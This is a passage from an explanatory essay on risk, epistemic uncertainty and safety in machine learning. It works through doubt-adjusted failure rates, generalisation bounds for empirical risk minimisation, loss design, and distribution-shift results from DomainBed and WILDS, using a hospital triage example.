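The calculation for Hansson's ship, which allowed for a mistake in the analysis, works for other safety claims too. Suppose a manufacturer claims that a device fails at most once in a million uses. A regulator is 99% confident in the claim, and thinks that if it is wrong, the device fails at most once in 100 uses. The expected failure rate is then at most

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

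or about 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the claimed rate, and about 99% of it comes from the doubt. If the manufacturer now produces an equally convincing argument for 1 in a billion, the expected rate falls by only about 1%. If an independent check raises the regulator's confidence to 99.9%, it falls to about 1 in 91,000. Money spent on checking the argument does far more good here than money spent on improving the number.

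The formula comes from *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, where Bishop and colleagues apply it to new aircraft, among other systems. If the claimed rate is 1 in a billion, confidence in that claim is 99%, and the worst-case rate is 1 in 1,000, then the expected rate is about 1 in 100,000, or ten thousand times the claimed rate.

Accident-free use gradually lowers the expected failure rate, because a device with a very high rate would probably have failed already. The remaining concern is rates that are high enough to do damage but low enough to have caused no accidents so far. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, someone has 80% confidence in a rate of 1 in 100,000 and assumes nothing about how high the rate is if that is wrong. The expected rate falls to 1 in 10,000 only after about 1,000 uses without an accident.

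The calculation favours the Bayesians, since it turns epistemic uncertainty into expected harm. It also raises a difficulty for the idea that more uncertainty always means less safety. Compare the manufacturer's device with an old one that is known to fail exactly once in 10,000 uses. Over 10,000 uses, each will cause about one accident on average. But the new device will either almost never fail or, with a 1% chance, fail about a hundred times. If the regulator withdraws a device after its first accident, the old one has a 63% chance of causing that accident within 10,000 uses, and the new one has only about a 2% chance. The better understood device is the more dangerous one here, because a bad new device would reveal itself quickly. (If the first accident could destroy a city, quick discovery would be much less of a comfort.)

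The calculation needs an upper bound on the failure rate, and the regulator may not have one. Bishop and colleagues allow for an assessor who trusts no upper bound except 1, meaning that the device may fail every time. The formula then gives about 1 in 100, which is the 1% doubt. The engineering evidence now affects the result only through the confidence it produces.

A failure rate can't exceed 1, but the harm from each failure has no such limit. If nobody can say whether the worst accident would kill ten people or ten million, a 1% chance of it gives no usable figure for expected harm. A Bayesian can still choose a death toll, or a distribution over death tolls, and calculate the expected harm, but the result will mostly reflect that choice. For a new kind of system, the 99% is as much a guess as the error rate was for the ship's analysis. For systems with predecessors, such as aircraft,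 Bishop and colleagues recommend studying how often and how badly past safety claims were wrong.

### Risk defined by uncertainty

Other critics accept that epistemic uncertainty belongs in the concept of safety but think that Möller and his colleagues misdescribed the situation. The best known is the Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven, who replied to their paper in *Safety Science* in 2009 with "Safety is the antonym of risk for some perspectives of risk". He argues that the inverse of risk leaves out deficiencies in knowledge only if the analyst defines risk too narrowly. Aven defines risk as the consequences of an activity together with the uncertainty about them, so low risk already requires good knowledge.

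A definition of risk must include consequences as well as uncertainty. The outcome of a coin toss is uncertain, but it puts nobody at risk if nothing depends on it. The myths Aven lists in *Risk analysis and management* include the statements that risk is uncertainty, that risk equals the expected value, and that probabilities can express risk.

Norway's petroleum safety regulator, now called Havtil, adopted a definition of this kind in 2015. It changed the meaning of risk in its rules from a combination of probability and consequences to the consequences of an activity with the associated uncertainty. Havtil considers the older approach too narrow for managing risk. It also stresses that uncertainty is always "somebody's uncertainty", so a reader of an analysis needs to know who carried it out.

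Standal, Holen and colleagues (2023), in *An uncertain risk concept?*, interviewed 12 risk professionals from four oil and gas companies, most of whom reported that the change had made little difference to their methods. Some thought that probability and consequences already covered uncertainty, and one described the new emphasis as an "academic issue that doesn't concern me". Others treated uncertainty as a third factor alongside probability and consequences, or as the assumptions underlying the whole analysis. But many could now point to the regulator's definition when they told managers what they didn't know, without seeming vague or indecisive.

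Accounts from twelve people nominated by their own companies can't show what happened across an industry, and one of the twelve wasn't sure whether the definition caused the greater openness or whether it would have happened anyway. Still, greater openness is roughly what one would expect from a change of wording that gives people who already had doubts a reason to write them down.

People can also call safety the antonym of risk without using Aven's definition of risk. Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, does this in slides on aviation, where it quotes the Society for Risk Analysis's 2018 glossary, which calls safety the antonym of risk. The same slides define safety risk as the predicted probability and severity of a hazard's consequences, and multiply scores for the two on a grid. A reader who combines the two definitions would take safety to be the opposite of probability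 times severity, a view that Möller and Aven both reject.

### Where the disagreement changes a decision

The dispute between Möller and Aven is mostly about the meaning of the word "risk", as Möller's own remarks on its broad sense suggest. They would ask for the same tests in the case of the two energy plants and could reach the same decision.

The dispute with the Bayesians is substantive, because the two sides can make different choices given the same facts. But pure cases of disagreement are rare. They require two options with equal considered probabilities and equal consequences, more knowledge about one option than the other, and no chance to learn more or change course later. Where there is such a chance, a Bayesian also has reason to care about the difference in knowledge, as with the trial toss and the withdrawn device.

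The more common disagreement is about whether to assign a probability when little evidence supports any particular number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a practical division between probabilities that people can treat as known, such as the failure frequency of a component with a long, well-documented record, and uncertain ones that need continuous updating. A Bayesian could accept that division but would object to leaving the uncertain probabilities unstated, because someone still has to decide whether to use the device, and a decision made without a stated probability is harder to check. An opponent would reply that an invented figure looks just like a measured one once it is in a report. People make both mistakes, and giving an interval along with its assumptions is a reasonable defence against them.

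Neither side defends treating a measured average as a known probability for every future case. At the referral centre, a Bayesian would add a term for the chance that the patients differ from the hospital's, and an opponent would consider a wider range of error rates. Both adjustments need information or judgement from outside the 10,000 records.

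## What empirical risk minimisation promises

How much the 10,000 records can establish on their own is a question for statistical learning theory, which grew out of work that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published in 1971. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, a short conference paper from 1991, sets the problem up as follows. Inputs, such as patient descriptions, come independently from a fixed distribution. A "supervisor" supplies the right answer for each one. The learning machine can carry out any rule h in some set H and has to choose one. The best choice is the rule with the lowest true risk,

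R(h) = Σ P(x, y) · L(h(x), y),

where P(x, y) is the probability of a patient with description x and right answer y, L is the loss, and the sum covers every possible combination of the two. Vapnik describes the distribution P as "fixed but unknown", so nobody can calculate R(h). He replaces it with the average loss on the m training records, which is the empirical risk:

R_emp(h) = (1/m) · Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

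Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the rule in H that minimises this average. Several older methods are special cases, including least squares, which fits a line to data by minimising the squared distances.

Decision theorists reserve "risk" for known probabilities, so they would say that the hospital is choosing its rule under uncertainty. The theory of risk minimisation starts from an unknown distribution, and its main results concern how far a sample can make up for not knowing it. The names are therefore a poor basis for Varshney's claim that the risk minimisation principles, "as their names imply, do not deal with epistemic uncertainty".

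### A guarantee for a thousand rules

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 candidate rules and counts each wrong answer as a loss of 1. If someone fixes a single rule before looking at the records, the number of errors it makes on them behaves like the number of heads in 10,000 tosses of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far the observed share of errors can stray from the true one. The probability of a gap larger than ε is at most

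2 · exp(−2mε²).

For 10,000 records and a gap of 0.023, this comes to about 1 in 20,000.

The hospital doesn't fix its rule in advance, though. It picks the rule with the fewest errors, and one rule in a thousand may look good by luck. To rule this out, the theory requires all 1,000 gaps to be small at once. If each rule has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of a gap above 0.023, the chance that at least one of them has such a gap is at most 1,000 times as high, or 1 in 20. So with 95% probability, the true and empirical risks differ by at most 0.023 for every rule in the set, including the one the hospital picks. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the general form. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in a finite set H satisfies

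|R(h) − R_emp(h)| ≤ √( (ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ),

where |H| is the number of rules.

If the chosen rule errs on 2% of the records, its true error rate is then at most 4.3%. Its error rate on the records may be up to 0.023 below its true risk, and the best rule's may be up to 0.023 above, so the chosen rule's true risk is at most 0.046 above the lowest in the set. If all 1,000 rules are bad, the chosen rule will be bad too, but its error rate on the records will probably be high, and the hospital will notice. The number of candidate rules has little effect on the gap because only its logarithm enters the formula. With a million rules, the gap grows from 0.023 to 0.030. Four times as many patients would halve the gap.

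This calculation does not depend on P. The gap of 0.023 holds whether dangerous cases are common or rare, and whether the symptoms are informative or useless. Critics of the Bayesians proposed replacing a single distribution with a set of them. Here the set contains every possible distribution, and the guarantee covers the worst one. The guarantee therefore addresses one kind of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from having only a finite sample. The bound limits how large this uncertainty can be. In Young's division, it is the part that shrinks with more data from the same source, so the hospital can reduce it by collecting more records. The claim that ERM deals only with risk is therefore too strong.

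The guarantee depends on the i.i.d. assumption. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, quotes the theorist Peter Grünwald, who thinks the assumption "may actually be quite realistic in some situations", and cites Glenn Shafer as more sceptical. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, go much further, calling such guarantees circular because no finite record can establish the assumption. Few theorists would accept "circular", since the theorem openly states its assumption, but data on 10,000 past patients can't prove that the next patient comes from the same distribution.

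The 95% is the probability, before anyone collects the records, that the sample will be representative. If many hospitals each drew 10,000 records and followed this procedure, about 95% of them or more would find that every gap was within 0.023. Sterkenburg warns that once a particular hospital has its records and its rule, it doesn't follow that the gap for that rule is small with probability 95%. That conclusion is about how strongly to believe that the gap is small, and it needs a further argument. One such argument is that either the gap is small or something improbable has happened. Another is that people who always rely on such bounds will seldom be wrong. A Bayesian would find neither sufficient and would ask for a prior probability.

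### Larger sets of rules

Most learning methods choose from infinitely many rules. A rule that weights age and pulse, for instance, can give them weights of any value. Since counting the rules is then no use, Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted the different ways the rules can label a given group of patients. Four patients can be labelled "urgent" or "can wait" in 16 different ways, and a set of rules *shatters* the group if it contains a rule for each of the 16. The VC dimension of a set of rules is the size of the largest group it can shatter. Rules that draw a straight line across a chart of age against pulse can shatter some groups of three patients but no group of four, so their VC dimension is 3. The equivalent rules for n measurements have a VC dimension of n + 1.

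For a set with VC dimension d, Vapnik gives the following limit on how far true risk can exceed empirical risk, again with probability at least 1 − δ:

√( (d · (ln(2m/d) + 1) + ln(1/δ)) / m ).

Straight-line rules on ten measurements have d = 11. With 10,000 patients and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.098 for d = 11 and about 0.63 for d = 1,000. In the second case, a rule with no errors on the records could be wrong about most future patients and still satisfy the bound.

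Vapnik's remedy for this is structural risk minimisation (SRM). The engineer arranges sets of rules in order of size, each contained in the next, and finds the rule with the lowest empirical risk in each. She then chooses the one with the lowest value of

empirical risk + allowance for the size of the set,

where the allowance is a bound like the ones above. In other words, as Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues (1991), in *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, describe the method, she tunes the capacity of the classifier to the amount of training data. Suppose the best of the hospital's 1,000 rules errs on 2% of the records and the best of a larger set of a million rules errs on 1.5%. Adding the allowances of 0.023 and 0.030 gives 4.3% and 4.5%, so SRM picks the rule with the worse record. (An exact calculation would raise both allowances slightly, because the hospital is now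 looking at two sets.)

Vapnik reports that structural risk minimisation (SRM) helped in reading digits from the US mail. A neural network trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM) got 5.1% of the test digits wrong, while two methods based on SRM got 4.1% and 3.95% wrong. People get about 2.5% wrong. The 9,709 training digits and 2,007 test digits came from the same database, which is the kind of situation the theory covers.

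Today's neural networks fit the theory less well. Many have more parameters than training examples, and Zhao describes experiments in which such networks learned to reproduce randomly assigned labels almost perfectly. When a set of rules can fit anything, its VC dimension gives no useful bound. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2023) acknowledges the worry that the framework is starting to look outdated.

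Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that another long-established kind of bound works well for these networks. Before seeing the data, the engineer gives each rule a weight w(h), with the weights adding up to 1. The allowance for the rule she ends up with is then

√( (ln(1/w(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

Equal weights of 1/1,000 give almost the same result as before. She can instead give more weight to rules that compress to a small file, as large trained networks often do. For a network with millions of parameters that sorts small photographs into ten classes, Wilson cites an upper bound of 16.6% on the error rate, which holds with at least 95% probability. Random guessing would be wrong about 90% of the time. So learning theory can give useful bounds for at least some large networks, although this bound still applies to the average error over one fixed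 distribution.

### Twenty patients

An average describes a long run of patients, and a small clinic may see only a few. Varshney and Alemzadeh use the term "operational risk" for the average loss on the cases a system actually handles. Suppose the triage tool's true error rate is 2% and a clinic uses it on 20 patients. The chance that it gets all 20 right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, and the clinic would then see an error rate of zero. In the other 33% of cases the tool makes at least one error, and the clinic sees a rate of 5% or more. A hospital that used the tool on 2,000 patients would almost certainly see a rate between 1% and 3%.

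As with Möller's two medicines, this is a limit of averages and not epistemic uncertainty, since the calculation needs only the 2% error rate. The limit matters more to individual clinics than to a health ministry. If 1,000 clinics each use the tool on 20 patients, there will be about 400 errors among 20,000 patients, and the ministry can plan on that basis. But about a third of the clinics will have at least one error, which is a rate of 5% or more. For a model used on only a handful of patients, Varshney suggests caring less about the average error and more about the maximum.

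Epistemic uncertainty arises because the 2% is an estimate. If the clinic knows only that the true error rate is at most 4.3%, the chance of at least one error among its 20 patients could be as high as 58%.

### A condition that hardly affects the average

The rare condition affects 1 patient in 10,000 at the hospital. Even if the tool gets all of these patients wrong, they add at most 0.0001 to its error rate. The gap of 0.023 that the bound allows is about 230 times as large, so the guarantee can be valid and still give the hospital no information about these patients. A sharper bound helps only a little. The simple formula allows for rules that are wrong half the time, where chance variation is greatest, but Vapnik points out that the rules of interest have much lower error rates. For a rule with a true error rate of 2%, a standard refinement (Bernstein's inequality) reduces the gap to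 about 0.007, still about 70 times what the rare patients can contribute.

Unlimited data wouldn't solve the problem either. Suppose the hospital knows the true risk of two rules exactly. One gets every patient with the rare condition right and errs on 2% of the others, so its overall error rate is 1.9998%. The other gets every patient with the rare condition wrong and errs on 1.98% of the others, so its overall rate is 1.9898%. The second rule has the lower true risk, so a hospital that minimises risk should choose it. The hospital has no epistemic uncertainty here, since it knows all the probabilities. Its mistake is counting a missed emergency and a wasted bed as the same loss.

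### Loss and harm

The usual loss, L(h(x), y), does not account for whom an error affects, as in the spam filter example. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that a loss reflecting harm to people might also have to depend on the description x, giving L(x, h(x), y).

Their main example is a project on loans for solar panels for poor people in rural India. The applicant wants approval, whatever her application form suggests about her ability to repay. The lender wants to approve only those who are likely to repay. Society wants the system to treat groups fairly, for instance groups defined by gender or religion. The usual loss matches the lender's point of view. With simple numbers for illustration, the applicant's would look quite different:

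| | Usual loss | Applicant's loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved, and repays | 0 | 0 |
| Approved, and defaults | 1 | 0 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 1 | 1 |
| Refused, and would have defaulted | 0 | 1 |

In the last row the system predicts correctly and the applicant still loses, and in the second row it predicts wrongly at no cost to her. A more accurate system is therefore not always a better one for her. (One could object that a default may hurt her as well, in which case her second entry shouldn't be zero.)

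Society's interest in fairness is harder to put into such a table. The application forms included surnames, which in that part of India strongly indicate religion and caste. Using the surnames raised accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made the outcome less fair. Leaving them out didn't guarantee fairness, because other items on the form may be correlated with them. A loss that depends on x could count a wrongful refusal more heavily for some applicants than for others. But fairness between groups is a comparison of averages, so it can't be judged from a single case. It seems to need a constraint on the rule as a whole, and Varshney and Alemzadeh propose a limit on how much worse the average loss may be for one group than for another.

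The triage tool's problem is easier to fix. Suppose the hospital admits every patient whom the tool calls urgent, and sets a cost of 100 for missing a patient in danger and 1 for a needless admission. If a patient is in danger with probability p, making her wait has an expected cost of 100p, and admitting her has an expected cost of 1 − p. Admission is the better choice when

100p > 1 − p, that is, when p > 1/101,

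or about 1%. With equal costs, the cut-off would be 50%.

The choice of loss determines whether a patient between those two cut-offs is admitted or made to wait. Take 1,000 patients who each have a 3% chance of being in danger, and count a loss of 100 for each patient wrongly made to wait and 1 for each unnecessary admission. A tool that minimises errors makes them all wait and is wrong about 30 of them, for a total loss of 3,000. A tool that minimises total loss admits them all and is wrong about 970, for a total loss of 970. The hospital should prefer the second tool, even though its error rate on these patients is 97%.

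The new losses also reverse the ranking of the two rules with known risks. Missing every patient with the rare condition now adds 0.01 to the average loss per patient. If the errors that the second rule avoids are needless admissions, avoiding them reduces the average loss by only about 0.0002, so the hospital should now prefer the rule that treats patients with the rare condition correctly. The hospital is still minimising risk, and only the losses assigned to the errors have changed.

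However, the generalisation bound is no more informative about the rare condition than before. The gap it allows grows in proportion to the largest possible loss, from 0.023 to 2.3. The most that the rare patients can add to the average also grows, from 0.0001 to 0.01, so the gap is still 230 times as large.

The 1% cut-off also works only if the tool has the right value of p, which it estimates from the hospital's records. Suppose that 1 in 200 past patients with a certain set of symptoms was in danger. Waiting then has an expected loss of 0.5 and admission has one of almost 1, so the tool recommends waiting. If 1 in 20 such patients at the referral centre is in danger, the expected loss from waiting is 5, but the tool still recommends it.

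## When deployment data differ from training data

Nothing in the hospital's records indicated that the same symptoms would mean more danger at the referral centre. A designer's options for handling such a shift depend on which part of the distribution has changed.

### Four changes in the patients

There are two ways to split P(x, y), the probability of a patient with description x and right answer y:

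P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y).

Here P(y | x) is the probability of the answer y for patients who fit description x, and P(x | y) is the share of patients with the right answer y who fit description x. Four kinds of shift come up again and again:

- The inputs change, which specialists call covariate shift. A retirement home opens near the hospital, so more patients are over 80, but an 80-year-old with a given pulse and complaint is in as much danger as before. P(x) changes and P(y | x) doesn't.
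- The frequency of outcomes changes (label shift). A new telephone line persuades half of the people who can wait to stay at home, whatever their complaint. Patients in danger look the same as ever, but they make up a larger share. P(y) changes and P(x | y) doesn't.
- The mix of groups changes (subpopulation shift). Patients with the rare condition go from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 100, while the patients within each group stay the same.
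- The rule linking input to outcome changes (concept shift). Doctors start to prescribe a heart drug that slows the pulse, so a normal pulse no longer shows that a patient is well. P(y | x) changes.

Label shift also changes P(y | x), but an engineer can calculate the change. Suppose a set of symptoms is half as common among patients in danger as among the others. If 1% of all patients are in danger, then by Bayes' theorem a patient with those symptoms has about a 1 in 200 chance of being in danger. If 9.5% are, the chance is about 1 in 20. An engineer who knows the two percentages can correct the tool's probabilities without retraining it. No such formula exists for the heart drug, so somebody has to find out the right answers for new patients.

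The same change can also count as a different kind of shift depending on what the nurse writes down. If the rare condition causes a rash and she records it, the referral centre has more patients with that rash, but the rash indicates the same danger in both places. If she doesn't record it, patients with identical descriptions are in danger more often at the referral centre, so the rule linking description to answer has changed.

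### One unknown number in two places

Suppose nobody knows the tool's error rate e on patients with the rare condition. It errs on 2% of everyone else, so its overall error rate is

- at the hospital, 0.9999 × 0.02 + 0.0001 × e, which lies between 0.0200 and 0.0201
- at the referral centre, 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × e, which lies between 0.019 and 0.069.

The hospital can know the tool's overall error rate there almost exactly without knowing anything about e, the error rate on patients with the condition. At the referral centre, not knowing e leaves a range of possible overall error rates 500 times as wide. If the tool gets every patient with the condition wrong, those patients account for only 0.5% of its errors at the hospital, so e has almost no effect on which rule empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks using the hospital's data. At the referral centre, they account for 72% of its errors.

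Counting a missed emergency as 100 and a needless admission as 1 gives e more influence on training, but the range at the referral centre is still 500 times as wide. If the errors on ordinary patients are all needless admissions, the average loss lies between 0.02 and 0.03 at the hospital, and between 0.019 and 5.019 at the referral centre. (All these ranges assume that ordinary patients are the same in both places, which the referral centre would also have to check.)

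The direct way to narrow the range is to test the tool on patients who have the condition. If the tool correctly classifies 60 out of 60, the referral centre can say with 95% confidence that e is below 5%, which lowers the top of its range from 0.069 to about 0.0215. The referral centre will see 60 such patients among its next 1,200 or so, whereas the hospital would have to see about 600,000 patients to find that many with the condition.

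### Making one patient count as 500

A designer who knows the deployment distribution can keep the old records and change how much each one counts. The method goes back to the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira, who set it out in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Each training case gets the weight

w(x) = P_deploy(x) / P_train(x),

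the ratio of its probability in deployment to its probability in training. Multiplying P_train(x) by this weight gives P_deploy(x), so the weighted average loss on hospital patients has the same expected value as the ordinary average at the referral centre. This requires that P(y | x) is the same in both places, and that every kind of patient who turns up in deployment had some chance of turning up in training.

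If the nurse records the rash, a patient with the rare condition gets a weight of 0.05/0.0001, or 500, and everyone else gets about 0.95. If the 10,000 records contain exactly one patient with the condition, the weighted error rate is 0.019 when the tool gets him right and 0.069 when it gets him wrong. These are the two ends of the range that the referral centre started with. The estimate is correct on average over many possible samples, but in this sample it depends almost entirely on one patient. There is also a 37% chance that the sample contains no such patient, in which case the weighted error rate is 0.019 whatever the value of e.

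Statisticians measure this loss of information by the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision:

(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 10,000² / (500² + 9,999 × 0.95²) ≈ 386.

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) adapts Hoeffding's inequality to weighted samples, which here means replacing the sample size of 10,000 with an effective sample size of 386. For the hospital's 1,000 candidate rules, this raises the bound on the gap between true and empirical risk from 0.023 to 0.117. The new bound is more than twice the 0.05 that patients with the rare condition can add to the error rate at the referral centre, so the guarantee is as uninformative about them as before. Capping the weight at 50 would raise the effective sample size to about 7,900, but the condition would then count as if it affected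 about 0.5% of patients instead of 5%.

Weighting isn't always necessary. Tian (2024), following Shimodaira, explains in *Lecture 3* that ordinary training already adapts to a change in the inputs if the set of candidate rules contains the true one. The true rule has the lowest expected loss for each description, so it is also the best for any mix of descriptions. For instance, if danger rises in a straight line with age, the hospital's many 40-year-olds help determine the line for 85-year-olds. If danger rises slowly until 70 and steeply afterwards, a straight line fitted mostly to younger patients will be too low at 85, and giving older patients more weight will bring it closer to the true danger at that age.

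All this assumes that we can specify P_deploy and P_train. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that the correction can't be used when nobody can find out which distribution the samples came from.

### A bound with a term that nobody can check

A designer who doesn't know the weights can still ask how much worse a tool may do in a new place. Ben-David and colleagues give an upper limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h in a set with VC dimension d satisfies

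R_deploy(h) ≤ R_train(h) + ½D + 4 · √( (2d · ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ)) / m′ ) + λ.

R_train(h) is the rule's true error rate where the training data come from, about 2% for the triage tool at the hospital.

½D measures how different the patient descriptions are at the hospital and the referral centre. Two candidate rules disagree on some fraction of the descriptions from each place, and ½D is the largest difference between those two fractions for any pair of rules, in samples of m′ descriptions from each place. It can be calculated without knowing the right answers. In practice, engineers approximate it by training a classifier to guess which place a description came from. If the classifier does little better than chance, they treat D as small.

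The square-root term allows for error in estimating D from samples. For straight-line rules on ten measurements, it is about 0.6 with 10,000 descriptions from each place and about 0.07 with a million from each.

λ is the lowest value that R_train(h) + R_deploy(h) takes for any single rule in the set. If no rule does well in both places, λ is large and the bound promises little. In an extreme case, the descriptions are identical in both places but every right answer is reversed. A perfect rule at the hospital would then be wrong about every patient at the referral centre. The first two terms would be zero, and λ would be 1.

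Estimating λ requires labelled examples from the deployment distribution. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of them to estimate λ accurately wouldn't need to adapt a rule learned from another distribution.

In the triage example, the nurse's notes determine which term is large. If she records the rash, two rules that differ only on patients with the rash disagree about 0.01% of patients at the hospital and 5% at the referral centre. ½D is then at least about 0.05, and adding the hospital's 2% gives 0.07, close to the top of the range calculated directly. If there is no rash and the notes for patients with the condition look like everyone else's, D is close to zero and λ is the large term. In that case, a manager who checked only whether the new patients resembled the old ones would find nothing wrong.

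Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews, which a program had to classify as positive or negative. They trained the program on reviews of one type of product, such as books or kitchen goods, and tested it on clothing reviews. The easier it was to tell the training reviews from the clothing reviews, the more errors the program made on clothing. They ignored λ because they thought one good rule for all products probably exists, since words of praise are much the same everywhere. This assumption is plausible for reviews, but they based it on their knowledge of the subject rather than on the bound.

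They also worked out how to combine plentiful training data with a few labelled cases from the new setting. With values close to those of their experiment, it is best, according to the theory, to ignore the original training data once there are about 3,130 labelled cases from the new setting, even if the original data are unlimited. A referral centre might gain more from labelling its own patients than from requesting another 100,000 hospital records.

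### What ERM and its rivals scored

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of training methods meant to cope with shift. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of them with ERM on seven image datasets, using its own test suite, DomainBed. Each dataset contains several domains, meaning sources or styles, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained networks on all domains but one and tested them on the one left out. One of the eight methods, CORAL, pushes a network to represent every domain with the same averages and correlations. Another, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for features for which the same rule is best in every domain. To compare the nine methods fairly, they tried 20 random settings of each and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 neural networks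 in total.

ERM got 67.0% of the test images right on average. CORAL, the best method, got 67.2%, and the worst got 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three ways of choosing the settings, and no method beat ERM's average by more than one point with any of them. Their ERM also beat the best earlier results they found on four of the datasets. They attributed this mainly to a larger network, randomly altered copies of the training images and careful tuning. *ERM++* (2023) tuned ERM further and reported better results on DomainBed than the earlier versions of ERM and all recent specialised methods.

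These results are weak evidence that ERM copes with shift, though critics of Varshney's claim could cite them. ERM correctly classified 47.2% of photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, and the best method 49.3%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask whether ERM is the best achievable or only as bad as every alternative. They also say that no one can test whether training and test cases come from the same distribution, or whether the rival methods' assumptions hold.

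ERM's rivals may have lacked information about deployment. One of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's datasets consists of handwritten digits in which colour is a misleading clue to the answer. When they chose the settings using data from the training domains, ERM got 52.0% right and IRM 51.8%. When they also used data from the test domain, which stands in for deployment, ERM got 58.5% and IRM 70.2%.

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) collected ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, unlike the shift from photographs to cartoons, which few real systems would face. They compared ERM's performance with and without the shift, and then tried CORAL, IRM and a method that trains for the worst-off group.

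| Task | Test cases under shift | ERM without shift | ERM with shift | Best of the three other methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | A new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| Flagging toxic comments | The demographic group with the lowest accuracy | 92.2% | 56.0% | 70.0% |
| Classifying land use in satellite images | Later years, in the region with the lowest accuracy | 48.6% | 32.3% | 31.7% |
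| Completing computer code | New code repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% | 65.9% |

The specialised methods clearly helped only with toxic comments, where the training data included all the groups and the best method used group labels. Even there, 70.0% is far below 92.2%.

Koh and colleagues explain that a drop like the one for tumours is hard to interpret. The 93.2% comes from the training hospitals' slides and the 70.3% from the new hospital's, so some of the difference could be because the new hospital's slides are harder to read. Results for the new hospital also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The land-use comparison is easier to interpret because Koh and colleagues tested both models on the same kind of images. The models differed in that the better one had trained on some images of that kind. It scored only 48.6%, so the task was hard even without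 the shift, but the other model's further drop of 16 points is due to the shift.

WILDS can't show how often distribution shift harms performance, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large performance drops. They left out several real shifts that made little difference, including sentiment in Yelp reviews across users and over time, and object recognition by self-driving cars in different locations. Later, WILDS 2.0 added unlabelled data, and *Wild-Time* (2022) introduced seven datasets with shifts that occur over time.

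### Whether broad pretraining has narrowed the gap

Most of those networks learned from a limited collection of images. Developers now usually start from a pretrained model, which has already been trained on an enormous range of data. CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, learned from hundreds of millions of captioned web images. It did far better than earlier networks on sketches, paintings and other styles that researchers had used to test networks under shift.

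The web is full of sketches and paintings, so a model trained on web images may handle them well because it has already seen many like them. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labelled thousands of images by hand as natural photographs, renditions such as drawings, or ambiguous, and used them to train classifiers to sort 200 million web images. At least 16 million were renditions. An earlier study had removed near-copies of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that the model still did well, but millions of other drawings remained. Mayilvahanan and colleagues instead trained CLIP on 57 million images that were almost all natural photographs, and its performance on renditions fell markedly. They conclude that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of coping with unfamiliar domains.

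"Illusion" is a little harsh, because someone who wants a program to recognise sketches gets one whether it generalised from photographs or learned from other sketches. The distinction does matter for a safety assessment. If the program learned from other sketches, its good results on sketches are no evidence of how it would perform on a kind of image that the web lacks.

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) varied the domains that CLIP trained on and found that more variety helped with unfamiliar domains. These models still did worse than one that had seen similar samples. Training on some classes of object in a given style also didn't always help with other classes in that style. For example, a model trained on sketches of dogs might not recognise a sketch of a chair.

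Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, studied the effect of training a pretrained image-text model further for a particular task. Before this extra training, they measured how closely the model matched each test image with the text of its correct label. Accuracy after the extra training could be almost zero for poorly matched images and was close to perfect for well matched ones. When they split five DomainBed datasets by this measure, every method did badly on the poorly matched images, and recent methods did no better there than older ones. On the well matched images, some methods beat a model trained on the test domain itself. This suggests that the recent gains came mostly from pretraining. But a poor match may also mean that an image is unusually hard or has the wrong label, so the split probably exaggerates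 how badly the methods cope with images that are merely unfamiliar.

Broad pretraining has therefore narrowed the gap on the usual tests, largely by making unfamiliar cases familiar. Its effect on cases that are still unfamiliar is harder to judge, partly because few remain to test on. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that leaks of test material into pretraining often compromise evaluations of these models, and calls for harder tests. The evidence here also comes from CLIP-type models, which work with images and captions, and may not apply to the largest models of 2026.

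A model pretrained on 10,000 records from each of 500 hospitals like this one would have about 500 examples of the rare condition in its training data instead of one. That would be a real improvement for the referral centre, as long as the condition means the same thing everywhere and the records identify it. Pretraining on 500 times as many records from hospitals with no cases of the condition would be more like adding observations from Young's room A. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, write that resolving the uncertainty from a shift typically takes new data, recalibration or explicit knowledge of the new domain.

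## When nobody can say which distribution the samples came from

The referral centre could reweight the hospital's records because it knew how common the rare condition was in both places. The weights depend on the ratio of those two figures, so they can't be calculated if either is missing. Varshney and Alemzadeh are referring to such cases when they write that the distribution behind the samples sometimes "cannot be known".

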